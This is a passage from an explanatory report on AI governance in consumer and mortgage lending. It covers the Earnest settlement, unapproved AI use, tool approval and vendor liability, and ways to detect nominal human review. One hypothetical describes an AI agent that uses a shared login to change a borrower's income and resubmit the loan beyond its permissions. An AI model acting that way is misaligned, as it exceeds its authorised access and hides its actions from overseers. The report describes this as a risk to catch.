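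If a bank made the fee error today, the April 2026 model risk guidance might not cover it, because the error was in a fixed formula. Banks would still benefit from testing such formulas.

### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations makes and refinances private student loans, and until 2020 it also made personal loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of models, human discretion and automatic rules. The allegations below come from the settlement document, the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

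Earnest's models scored each applicant and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. The company's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the models on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but didn't explain how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. According to the attorney general's office, some applicants with similar finances received different results.

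The office alleged both an operating failure and a design failure. Underwriters allegedly ignored the requirement for senior approval, which would be an operating failure. The list of factors was a design failure because it gave no way to weigh them, so decisions would have been inconsistent even if everyone had read it carefully.

Human inconsistency could also have spread into the software. The office alleged that Earnest trained its refinancing model on arbitrary human choices of variables, then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. If so, some of the people who were supposed to correct the software had helped create its faults, and removing the underwriters' discretion later would not have removed its effects.

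Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's borrowers default on their loans. Two people with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because of where they had studied. The office alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder). It did so before the applicant had submitted a full application, so nobody assessed whether the person could repay.

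The allegations about denial notices show how a drop-down menu can produce false reasons. Employees who refused an applicant had to choose one to three reasons from the menu, which at various times lacked some of the educational factors that the models used, such as the cohort default rate and school rank. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another one, and even a conscientious employee could not have sent an accurate notice.

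Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons for refusals automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how that model had reached its decision. The employee therefore lacked the evidence needed for a real review.

Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy. The clearest operating failure was that the officer never received one from any employee. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

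The settlement does not give the number of applicants affected, so readers cannot judge the scale of the harm from it. The state exposed the problems by investigating Earnest's lending and advertising, and the settlement refers to internal chats in which employees worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments. The attorney general decides how to use the $2.5 million and may, but need not, pay some of it to consumers.

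Earnest also agreed to change how it oversees its lending:

- It must test its models and automatic rules for fair lending every year, and consider further tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
- It must keep records of each model's inputs and predictions, how it used them, and the result, and retain documentation of lending decisions for four years.
- It must be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every denial notice.
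- It must set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.
- It must stop using the cohort default rate, school rank and the automatic refusal based on immigration status.

After an initial review and any corrections, Earnest has to report to the state every year for three years.

A similar case might be harder to bring under federal law now, because the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026. But the Massachusetts case also relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB's change does not alter. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the attorney general's office noted that it had told companies in April 2024 that existing state law applies to AI.

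The Earnest settlement does not require a person to review each application. Its rules on human judgment apply only "to the extent" that Earnest uses human judgment. If it does, it must train its underwriters, check their decisions every year and control their overrides. Earnest could therefore comply by removing all of its underwriters' discretion, as long as it tested the software that replaced them.

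## What counts as unapproved AI use, and how is it found?

Unapproved AI use, often called "shadow AI", means using an AI tool that the lender has not authorized, or using an authorized tool outside its permitted purpose. Wells Fargo and Earnest knew which software they were running, so they could have tested it. But if an employee pastes a borrower's tax return into a chatbot at home, the lender has no test results, no contract with the chatbot's supplier and usually no record of the use. Unapproved use can also happen without any employee breaking a rule, if a vendor adds AI to a product the lender already has.

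### Four forms of unapproved use

The most familiar form is an employee using a public chatbot on a borrower's file. For example, a loan processor might upload 80 pages of tax returns to a free chatbot to work out a self-employed borrower's income. The borrower earned $84,000 last year and $60,000 the year before, an average of $6,000 a month. The chatbot leaves out the earlier return and gives $7,000, which the processor types into the file. If the borrower's monthly debts are $2,800, the debt-to-income ratio appears to be 40% instead of 47%. The borrower's tax data are also with a company that has made no commitments to the lender, and the file doesn't show where the $7,000 came from.

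In May 2026, an employee of Pennsylvania's Community Bank uploaded customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unauthorized AI application while preparing a presentation, according to Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*. The employee used a personal account on a personal device, although the bank offered an approved AI tool. The bank had the data deleted before the vendor could train its model on them, but its parent company still judged the incident serious enough to report to investors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the report as the first US securities filing of its type to result from unauthorized AI use rather than an outside attack.

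Vendors cause a second form of unapproved use when they add AI to a product the lender already uses. Suppose a lender approved a document reader that left a field blank when a pay stub was too blurred to read. After a routine update, a language model fills the field with a plausible number instead. The lender may refuse a borrower because of that made-up income. The vendor may also now send borrowers' documents to another company that runs the model. Brian Vieaux, president of the mortgage standards body MISMO, wrote in National Mortgage Professional's *August 6 Isn't The Finish Line* (2026) that nearly every lender uses AI, sometimes without realizing it.

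Applying an approved tool to a new purpose is also unapproved use. For example, a lender might approve a model that predicts which website visitors will finish an application, so that its marketing staff know whom to call. In a busy month, a manager might start using the same scores to choose which applications underwriters open first. Applicants with low scores could then wait weeks longer, and some could lose the house they wanted to buy. This creates a fair lending risk, because the model may rely on location or browsing behavior, which can stand in for race or age, and nobody tested it for this use. If an applicant gives up because of the delay, the file will show a withdrawal but not the ranking that caused the delay.

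Finally, an agent can act beyond its permissions. Suppose a lender allows an agent to request missing documents but not to change a loan file. To save time, someone gives it a loan processor's login, which allows both. The agent finds a newer pay stub, updates the income and resubmits the loan to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The new income may well be right, but the agent had no approval to enter it, and the change appears in the log under the processor's name.

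In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Financial Times. Those answers presumably describe the autonomy firms meant to give, which is less than an agent has when it uses someone else's login.

### How a lender approves a tool

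No US rule sets out a procedure for approving an AI tool. For a language model that summarizes loan files, a sensible procedure drawing on the OCC's framework for examiners and on Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AI rules might work as follows.

The head of underwriting requests the tool and explains what it is for and what data it needs. Someone outside the underwriting department then rates the risk. That person can consider where the tool came from, how broad its permissions are and which other systems depend on it, as well as the harm a mistake could do. The summarizer should not get a low rating just because it only produces text.

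Next the lender tests it, perhaps on 200 closed files for which experienced underwriters have already listed the important facts. Suppose the summaries omit an important fact in 6 files, or 3%. That may be acceptable if underwriters will still read the documents and use the summary to navigate them, but not if the summary will replace the documents. Even if the summaries omitted no important facts in the 200 files, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

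The test result therefore helps determine the permitted uses. According to Morrison Foerster, the record of those uses under the OCC's framework can also state which people or programs may start the tool and when the bank should suspend it. Because one program can call another, a lender might let underwriters request a summary but not let an AI agent request one and act on it.

The lender names an owner for the tool in addition to the owner of its AI policies. According to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, senior management at Freddie Mac's sellers and servicers must approve the AI policies. This means at least the chief information, technology, information security or risk officer. Approving a policy doesn't approve a specific tool, so the lender still has to decide who can approve the summarizer.

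The approved tool then goes into the inventory, the lender's list of all the AI it uses. An entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | File summarizer, version 4.2, from an outside vendor |
| Owner | Head of underwriting |
| Permitted use | Helping underwriters find relevant pages in files they will read |
| Forbidden uses | Writing reasons for denials, replacing the documents |
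| Who or what may start it | Underwriters only |
| Data and access | Can read loan files, cannot change them |
| Last test | 200 files, 6 with an important omission |
| When to suspend it | More than 10 omissions in a repeat of the test |

A lender without an inventory of its AI tools would struggle to answer Fannie Mae's questions promptly, although Fannie Mae's letter does not mention one. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) makes the same argument about Freddie Mac's rules. KPMG sells help with building inventories, but the argument is sound. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* points out that Fannie Mae's letter also covers tools used outside underwriting, so the inventory should include them.

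Under the OCC's framework, a bank may revise the documented purpose and reassess the risk after a material change. A new purpose, a new data source or wider permissions should clearly count as material. New versions are harder to judge, because some vendors update their models every few weeks and repeating the full approval each time would be unworkable. The lender could instead repeat the 200-file test after each update and renew the full approval only if the results get noticeably worse or the vendor has changed what the tool does.

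### Who pays when a vendor's AI goes wrong

A seller/servicer is responsible for its vendors' AI as well as its own. Freddie Mac's rules also include an indemnity, which requires the seller/servicer to cover Freddie Mac's losses from that use of AI. Suppose a vendor's document reader overstates income on 40 of a lender's loans and Freddie Mac loses $600,000 on them. Freddie Mac can claim that sum from the lender. If the lender's contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000, the lender bears the other $500,000, even though its employees did nothing wrong.

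KPMG says Freddie Mac's indemnity clause makes the seller/servicer assume all the financial liability. That slightly overstates the clause's reach, because it protects Freddie Mac and does not determine what a vendor or lender owes a borrower. Fannie Mae's AI letter has no equivalent clause, as Cooley notes, but Fannie Mae's other contract terms still apply.

Lenders that finance apartment buildings face similar terms. Freddie Mac's *Multifamily Seller/Servicer Guide* (2025) includes an AI indemnity clause dated December 2024, a year before the company announced its framework for ordinary home loans. Fannie Mae extended its own AI requirements to apartment lenders in a letter dated July 1, 2026, effective 120 days later.

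### Comparing the inventory with other records

A lender can look for unapproved tools by comparing its inventory with records it already keeps. Network records show which AI services people connected to from the office or a company laptop. Purchasing records show subscriptions, including those employees claimed as expenses. Access records show which applications can read company email or files, and which accounts changed a loan.

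When network records show connections to AI services that are not in the inventory, the lender still has to find out what employees used them for. One employee may have been planning a holiday, and another may have uploaded bank statements. Data loss prevention software can help distinguish these cases because it checks what people send for sensitive information, such as Social Security numbers, and can block it.

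None of these records show AI use on a personal phone connected to a mobile network, and purchasing records also miss free tools. If a vendor adds AI to an approved product, the product may connect to the same address as before, so the network traffic looks normal. Traffic also looks normal when a manager uses the marketing scores to rank loan applications.

Access records are the best way to catch an AI agent doing something it isn't permitted to do. If the agent has its own account, the lender can compare every logged action with the permitted ones, and a single change to an income field will stand out among thousands of document requests. This doesn't work if the agent shares a processor's login. A lender should therefore give each agent a separate account with permissions that block anything the policy forbids.

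### Asking vendors

A lender mostly has to ask vendors what AI their products contain. It can require an attestation, a signed statement of what AI is in a product, and notice before each change. In National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance In Mortgage Banking* (2026), the managing partner of the mortgage law firm Brody Gapp recommends contract rights to test evidence, audits and notice of changes. The article also recommends that vendors disclose their subcontractors, which would show whether a vendor sends borrowers' documents to another company's model.

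A vendor can attest honestly and still miss some AI use, because it may not regard a new feature as AI, may not know what its own supplier has changed, or may add the feature a week after signing. Wilson Sonsini warns that a vendor's certification does not guarantee that AI added in a routine update meets the lender's standards for handling data. MISMO planned to introduce a certification for mortgage vendors in August 2026, and Vieaux wrote that the certification should not replace a lender's own checks.

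Many firms still rely heavily on vendors' word. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey considered most important. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and not all of them were lenders.

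A lender can also check for changes itself by running the same 50 documents, including a few blurred ones, through the reader every month and seeing whether a field that used to be blank now contains a number. This works even if the vendor doesn't announce a change, but only for changes that affect those 50 documents.

### Tracing a figure to its source

Another method is to pick a figure in the loan file, such as the self-employed borrower's $7,000 income, and trace it back to its source document. If the figure doesn't come from any document or worksheet, the processor has to explain it. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) reports that TRUE, a mortgage technology company, has published a guide to this kind of tracing, which follows borrower information from the source document through AI processing, validation and human review to the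 lender's loan system.

Tracing figures to their sources can reveal the use of a chatbot on a personal phone, which network records cannot. It can also find errors unrelated to AI, which makes the work easier to justify. But it takes time, so most lenders would have to trace only a sample of files. If 1% of files contain an untraceable figure, a random sample of 100 files has about a 63% chance of including at least one such file, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

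Tracing misses cases where the chatbot was right. If the chatbot had answered $6,000, the tax returns would support the figure and the file would look normal, although the borrower's tax data would have left the lender. Tracing also works poorly for advice, because an underwriter who asks a chatbot whether a borrower seems risky and then writes a refusal in their own words leaves no figure to trace.

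### Asking staff

Employees usually know about unapproved use long before anyone else. They may report it if the lender makes clear that an honest, early report will not end their career. Early reports help because the lender may still be able to have the data deleted, as Community Bank did. Most US states also set deadlines for telling people about a data breach, typically 30 to 90 days.

Employees who fear punishment will keep quiet, and others won't realize they have anything to report. Someone who has never been told that a summarizing button in their email program uses AI is unlikely to report using it. Of employees surveyed at UK financial firms, 55% had never had formal training in using AI tools, according to HRreview's *UK financial services employees call for AI transparency and safeguards*. In the same survey, 38% did not know whether their employer monitored what AI tools produced,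 and another 21% said it did not.

### How common is it?

The available surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is widespread in finance, but they measure different things, and companies with something to sell sponsored them. *Financial firms face shadow AI risk, Nutanix finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey by Nutanix, which sells cloud software. For *The Future of AI in Financial Services*, LexisNexis, a legal and business information company, asked professionals about their own behavior. Smarsh, which sells software for monitoring communications, surveyed 2,000 people for its UK study (FF News, *New Smarsh UK Survey Shows AI Adoption Surges in Financial Services*). PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, surveyed office workers in general (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*).

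| Sponsor | Who answered | Main finding | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutanix | IT executives in financial services | 66% encounter AI applications or agents that employees outside IT brought in | How many employees do this |
| LexisNexis | Financial professionals | Nearly half use unauthorized tools at work | What they use them for |
| Smarsh | 2,000 UK employees in finance and insurance | 37% frequently use public AI tools | Whether their employers allow it |
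| PagerDuty | Office workers in all sectors | About two-thirds secretly use banned tools | Whether finance is similar |

The LexisNexis figure comes closest to measuring unapproved AI use. The Nutanix figure is higher but less informative, because an executive who has found one unauthorized chatbot in a company of 5,000 people could answer yes. The Smarsh figure includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many employers provide.

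None of these surveys has a separate figure for mortgage lenders. The nearest evidence is the Brody Gapp partner's statement that most lenders lack a complete list of their AI tools. This is a lawyer's impression, not a count, but it is plausible given how many vendors a typical lender uses. Nobody knows how many loan files contain a number from an unapproved chatbot.

Records of actual use don't depend on people disclosing what they do. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Risk Report* (2026) uses such records from 2025 and describes employees entering financial data into AI tools through personal accounts. However, Cyberhaven sells data protection software, and such records cannot include unmonitored devices.

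### Bans or approved tools?

A ban on public AI tools is easy to impose and gives a lender clear grounds to discipline someone who uploads a tax return. But it may change where people use AI more than whether they use it. Huntress' *Shadow AI Is Outpacing Governance in Financial Services*, a security vendor's article, warns that employees may respond to blocked tools by switching to personal devices, which are the hardest for a lender to check. The PagerDuty survey also suggests that many people ignore bans. The opinion article in American Banker on the new model risk guidance called a prohibition an "instruction" and argued that governance requires auditable evidence that people follow it.

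Employees have reasons to take the risk. American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders* notes that employees who use AI secretly can be more productive and may get better performance reviews. Until someone traces the figures, a processor who finishes 12 files a day with a chatbot will look better than a colleague who finishes 9 without one.

The alternative is to supply an approved tool. Corey Gross, who leads AI work at Q2, told Tearsheet that employees bypass such a tool because it isn't good enough, and that the cause is "rarely a governance or compliance issue". Q2 sells software to banks, so it may have an interest in that explanation. The Community Bank case shows that supplying a tool is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether Gross is right about the cause. The approved tool may have been poor, or the employee may have just preferred a familiar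 app.

The best policy for a mortgage lender is probably to ban a narrow set of AI uses and give employees a good approved tool. The Brody Gapp partner recommends prohibiting employees from entering borrowers' private information into consumer AI tools unless the lender has a contract with strong protections. Employees can follow that rule without giving up AI, and it covers the uses most likely to harm borrowers. They couldn't follow a ban on all AI, because vendors keep adding it to the software that processors use every day.

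Approval also has to be reasonably quick. If the lender takes six months to approve a tool for reading tax returns, processors still have to handle returns in the meantime and may use unapproved tools to do it. Once they have the approved tool, some will use it for things the lender never tested, such as drafting the reasons for a denial, but the lender can then check the tool's logs to see what they asked it to do.

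## How does a lender detect that its reviewers are not really reviewing?

The most direct way is to plant known errors in loan files and count how many the reviewers catch. A lender can also have another underwriter redo some files without seeing the first result. Override rates and review times are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a team that reads nothing can have the same override rate as a careful team with accurate software. All of these methods depend on a detailed log of each decision.

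### What the log has to contain

The log entry below is for the applicant whose $5,200 monthly pay the software misread as $520. In this version of the case, the file reached an underwriter, who confirmed the refusal.

| Record | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Document reader 3.4, credit rules 7.1 | Finding everyone affected by a faulty version |
| Inputs | Monthly income $520, monthly debts $1,300 | Checking the figures against the documents |
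| Recommendation | Decline, debt-to-income ratio over the limit | Counting overrides |
| Reviewer | Underwriter 6 | Comparing reviewers |
| Time spent | 10:02:10 to 10:02:52 | Finding reviews too short for reading |
| Evidence opened | Summary screen only | Checking whether the reviewer saw the pay stub |
| Final decision | Decline | Counting overrides, finding refused applicants |
| Reason | "Debts too high for income" | Checking the denial notice |

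This entry should make a manager suspicious. The underwriter took 42 seconds, never opened the pay stub and repeated the system's reason.

The software should record which documents a reviewer opens and when, because a reviewer can tick a "documents reviewed" box out of habit. When someone corrects a figure, the log should keep the old value. If $5,200 replaces $520, the lender loses its evidence that the review worked. The log should also include files where the reviewer agreed with the system and files that nobody reviewed. Otherwise, the lender will know the number of overrides but not the total number of files.

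### Override rates

Suppose underwriters review 10,000 files and override the system on 50 of them, or 0.5%. That low rate could mean that the underwriters are rubber-stamping decisions or that the software is excellent. The lender can't tell which without knowing how often the system is wrong.

| System's error rate | Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Most that 50 overrides could have fixed |
|---|---|---|
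| 0.5% | 50 | All of them |
| 1% | 100 | One in two |
| 3% | 300 | One in six |
| 10% | 1,000 | One in 20 |

The last column assumes that every override was right. If the system is wrong on 3% of files and only 30 of the 50 overrides were right, the reviewers caught one error in ten. To calculate this, the lender has to know the system's error rate, which it can't get from counting overrides. The lender should also count corrections.

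The direction of the overrides also matters. Suppose the personal lender's system recommended approving 150 of the 230 files it referred to underwriters and declining the other 80. The underwriters declined 14 of the 150, a high-side rate of 9.3%, and approved 4 of the 80, a low-side rate of 5%. If they stopped questioning declines, the low-side rate would drop to zero, but the combined rate would fall only from 7.8% to 6.1%. A manager who watched only the combined rate could easily miss the change.

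Comparing reviewers' override rates is useful if the lender assigns files at random. If eight underwriters each review 600 files and override 4% on average, each should have about 24 overrides. An underwriter with only 6 is very unlikely to have so few by chance. But if the lender gives that underwriter the simplest files, 6 may be reasonable.

Chance can also make a careful reviewer look bad when overrides are rare. At an average override rate of 0.5%, an underwriter would be expected to make 3 overrides in 600 files and would have about a 5% chance of making none. Among eight equally careful underwriters, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one makes none.

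The lender should also compare override rates between groups of applicants. Over three months, underwriters might approve 12 of 150 white applicants whom the system would have declined (8%) but only 3 of 100 Black applicants (3%). Even if they treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. At the same rates over a year, with four times as many files, that chance would fall to about one in a thousand. The lender would then need to compare applicants with similar finances to see whether something other than race explains the gap.

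US mortgage lenders collect data on race and sex for government reporting, so they can run this comparison directly. Regulation B generally bars other consumer lenders from asking about race, so they must estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses. The estimates are often wrong for individuals but can still reveal a pattern across thousands of files.

### Review time

A very short review, such as 42 seconds for a 90-page file, shows that the underwriter did not read the file in that sitting. It doesn't prove that the decision was wrong or that the underwriter was careless. She may have read the file that morning and reopened it only to sign after the applicant's employer called back, so the lender should add up all the time she had it open. A single fact can also settle a case quickly, for example if the application is a duplicate. A manager should look at some of the quickly reviewed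 files before accusing anyone.

Long review times are even weaker evidence, since a file left open over lunch can be logged as a 45-minute review. Once reviewers learn that the lender is counting minutes, some will leave files open on purpose. The list of documents opened is less likely to mislead by accident, although an underwriter can still click on a pay stub without reading it.

Average review times can hide the problem. An underwriter who spends 23 minutes on half the files and one minute on the rest averages a respectable 12 minutes. A better measure is the number of files that fall below the minimum time the lender found by timing careful reviews.

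The lender can also check whether reviewers spend longer on harder files. A self-employed borrower's file with two years of tax returns should take more time than the file of a nurse with one employer. An underwriter who spends 90 seconds on each probably isn't reading either one properly. Another warning sign is a cluster of decisions, such as 35 in the last 20 minutes of the day.

If most of the team is too fast, workload is the likely cause, as it was with the affidavits at Wells Fargo.

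### Planted errors

To test reviewers directly, a lender can copy a closed file that experts have checked, change the applicant's name, and introduce one error, such as an income on the screen that doesn't match the pay stub. The lender then puts the file in the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the lender runs such tests but not which files are tests. Someone has to stop each test file before it leads to a real credit check, a letter or a submission to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU).

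If reviewers catch 33 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 55%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.55 ± 0.126

so the true rate is probably between about 42% and 68%. The lender now knows that its reviewers miss a large share of these errors, but it can't be sure that they catch more than half. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted errors, or 240.

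The same 60 errors are too few to judge individual underwriters. Each of eight underwriters would see seven or eight of them, and the confidence interval for someone who caught 4 of 8 would run from about 16% to 84%.

The catch rate can depend heavily on which errors the lender plants. Suppose 30 planted errors overstate an applicant's income and 30 understate it, and the reviewers catch 26 of the first kind and 7 of the second. They have caught 87% of the errors that could lead to a bad loan but only 23% of those that could lead to a wrongful refusal. A lender that planted only overstated incomes would report a catch rate of 87% and learn nothing about the risk to applicants.

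The lender also needs to include some files that experts have confirmed are correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who objected to every file would get a perfect score. If the system is wrong on 3% of files, and reviewers catch 55% of those errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct files, the review adds slightly more errors than it removes.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the person who invents them has never worked as an underwriter. The lender's own past mistakes are a better source of test errors. The lender should also keep planted errors rare, because reviewers look harder when they expect to find something. At 240 files a day, sixty errors spread over three months would be about 0.4% of the files.

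This is also a practical way to test reviews of AI-written summaries, for which the lending experiments provide no catch rates. The lender can delete an important deposit from the summary, leave it in the bank statement, and see whether the underwriter notices.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another underwriter decides the case from the original documents without seeing the software's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. This process, also called independent re-underwriting, can give the lender the error rate it needs to interpret its overrides.

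Suppose the lender takes a random sample of 400 reviewed files, and the second underwriter disagrees with the software on 22. A senior underwriter examines those 22 and concludes that the software was wrong on 12, the second underwriter was wrong on 4, and the lender's policy allowed either answer on the other 6. The software's estimated error rate is 12 in 400, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%.

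Without the senior underwriter, the lender would have counted all 22 disagreements as errors and estimated an error rate of 5.5%. Competent underwriters often disagree about a borrower with irregular income, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. But 3% is probably a little low, because it leaves out the files on which the software and the second underwriter made the same mistake. The senior underwriter should therefore also check some of the files on which they agreed.

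The lender can then check how the first reviewers handled the 12 wrong recommendations. If they corrected 2, their catch rate was about 17%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%. Planting errors is a cheaper way to measure the catch rate more precisely, while a blind review is better for measuring the system's error rate because it uses real mistakes. If reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors but only 2 of the 12 real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy.

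The second underwriter has to start from the pay stub, not the figure the software extracted. At 12 minutes each, the 400 files take 80 hours, not counting the senior underwriter's time.

Repayment data cannot replace this work. The OCC's April 2026 guidance includes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's estimates with what later happened. This helps check predictions of default, but refused applicants leave no repayment record, and a borrower may repay a loan that the lender approved by mistake.

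### How many closed loans do mortgage lenders have to check?

Lenders that sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac already have to run quality control reviews, in which people who did not make the original decision check a sample of loan files. These reviews are usually not blind, because the file contains the original decision and the underwriting system's findings.

Fannie Mae's *Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) covers checks before closing, and its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) covers checks afterwards.

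| | Before closing | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Monthly, including loans from each production channel | At least monthly, with a random sample and a separate targeted one |
| Minimum size | No fixed minimum, though Fannie Mae can impose one | For the random sample, 10% of monthly production or a statistically valid sample |
| Depth | Full-file reviews, plus optional checks of one element such as income | Full-file reviews for the random sample |
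| Timing | Early enough to correct the loan before closing | Whole cycle finished within 90 days of the month in which the lender paid out or acquired the loan |

Until 2026, Fannie Mae also required lenders to check at least 10% of the previous month's loans or 750 loans before closing. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed that minimum, and lenders had to follow the new rules for all reviews from July 1, 2026. Only checks before closing can stop a bad loan, so a lender that now checks very few files at that stage will find more of its mistakes after it has paid out the money.

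For the statistical sample after closing, Fannie Mae requires 95% confidence and 2% precision, based on six months of loans. If the lender expects a share p of its loans to have defects, the standard formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.02²

If p is 2%, the lender needs to sample about 188 loans every six months, and if p is 5%, it needs about 456. A lender that makes about 3,760 loans a year would also sample 188 every six months under the 10% method. According to Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider*, lenders that make 3,500 or fewer loans a year generally use the 10% method, and larger ones benefit from the statistical method, probably because the two methods require similar sample sizes near that volume.

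Freddie Mac's *QC factsheet*, a summary from 2021, similarly calls for written procedures, independence from the staff who originate and underwrite loans, and "effective sampling". Lenders must verify the borrower's information again, re-underwrite the loan, or both. The detailed terms are in Freddie Mac's guide for sellers and servicers.

### The chance of finding a defect

If a share p of files have a defect, the chance that one randomly chosen file is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n files are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the sample is small compared with the total. The chance of finding at least one defect is therefore

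1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of files are defective, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one defective file, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. A lender that makes 200 loans a month and checks 10% of them would check only 20 files, which gives it a 33% chance. After six months it would have checked 120 files, with a 91% chance. For a small lender, one month without a defect in the sample is therefore weak evidence that few files are defective.

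The formula assumes that quality control staff recognize every defect. If they notice only 70% of them, the lender needs 213 files instead of 149 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Quality control staff can also stop really reviewing, so it is worth planting a few errors in their files as well.

A defective loan doesn't by itself prove that the reviewer failed to review it. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) gives an example in which quality control staff corrected a borrower's monthly income from $10,000 to $7,000. The debt-to-income ratio rose from 37% to 53%, and DU no longer found the loan both acceptable and eligible. To find out why nobody caught the error earlier, the lender would have to check its log. The underwriter may have read the documents and miscalculated the income, which calls for better training or a better worksheet, or may never have opened them, which is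 evidence of a nominal review.

Fannie Mae recommends looking for trends across all defects, including minor ones, because they can reveal gaps in a lender's controls. Ten small income errors in files that the same underwriter signed off in under a minute each may reveal more about the quality of review than one serious error in a file that took half an hour.

Lenders can also use the targeted sample to check their reviewers. Fannie Mae lets them select loans to confirm that a control works as intended, so a lender could pull 100 files with very short review times and compare them with the random sample. If 7% of the quick files have defects and 2% of the random ones do, the short reviews are probably a problem. Similar defect rates would be harder to interpret, because the quick files may have been easier to review.

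Some of the 2026 changes make errors in automated data harder to find. Fannie Mae no longer requires lenders to reverify income data obtained automatically from one of its approved vendors, or to reverify anything in a targeted review. Reverifying the vendor data was mostly a waste of time, because it meant asking the same vendor for the same figure twice. But if the vendor's figure is wrong, both the underwriter and quality control may now accept it. A lender could still check a few of these figures against pay stubs.

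Fannie Mae also dropped its requirement that written action plans name the root causes of defects and the people responsible for fixing them. A lender that wants to know whether its reviews are real should keep recording root causes. Otherwise it may correct the same income error every month without learning that nobody opens the pay stubs.

### Why these samples miss wrongful refusals

Fannie Mae's random sample comes from loans that the lender has made or acquired, so it can't include anyone the lender refused, such as the $520 applicant. The share of wrongful refusals in the sample is therefore zero, and putting p = 0 into the formula gives a zero chance of finding one, whatever the sample size.

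To find such people, the lender has to sample its refusals separately. The personal lender refused 240 people, 150 automatically and 90 after an underwriter's review. Suppose it picks 50 at random from each group and has someone compare the documents with the data. If 4 of the automatic refusals and 2 of the underwriters' refusals were based on a mistake, the error rates are 8% and 4%. Applying each rate to its whole group suggests about 16 wrongful refusals among the 240.

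The lender should include applications that it closed as incomplete or that the applicant withdrew, since a software error or a long delay may have caused either outcome.

These checks won't count toward Fannie Mae's 10%, so a lender has to pay for them on top of its required reviews. But they may bring in some good customers it would otherwise have lost.

### Do the reasons match?

The reasons for a refusal appear in up to three places: the notice to the applicant, the model's output and the reviewer's notes. A lender can take a sample of refusals and compare the reasons given in each place.

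To check the model's reasons for a decision, the lender can rerun the application with one fact changed at a time, using the version of the model that made the decision. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is 23% or more, and the model gave someone 31%. The notice listed a short credit history as the reason. If the lender changes the history from eight months to eight years and the risk falls only to 30%, that reason explains very little. If halving the applicant's card balances lowers the risk to 21%, the notice should probably have listed the balances. This method is imperfect because facts such as age of accounts and credit limits tend to be correlated, and two facts may matter only in combination.

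Different mismatches point to different faults.

| Notice to the applicant | Model's main reason | Reviewer's record | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | Card balances | Card balances | The step that writes the notices |
| Unstable employment | Card balances | "Unstable employment", no employment documents opened | The reviewer added a reason without evidence |
| Debts too high for income | Debts too high for income | Income corrected, refused because of recent missed payments | The notice still gives the reason from before the correction |

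Repeated wording in an underwriter's notes can also be a sign that she isn't reviewing the files. If she enters "insufficient income" on 180 of 200 refusals, the lender should check whether she opened any income documents for them. The repetition alone doesn't prove that she skipped the review, because many of those applicants may have had low incomes. A detailed, varied note doesn't prove that someone read the file either, since a language model can write one from the summary screen in seconds. The documents she opened and the time she spent are better evidence than the wording of her notes.

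All three sources can agree and still be wrong. In the $520 case, the comparison would find no mismatch, because the mistake was in the income itself.

### When a test fails

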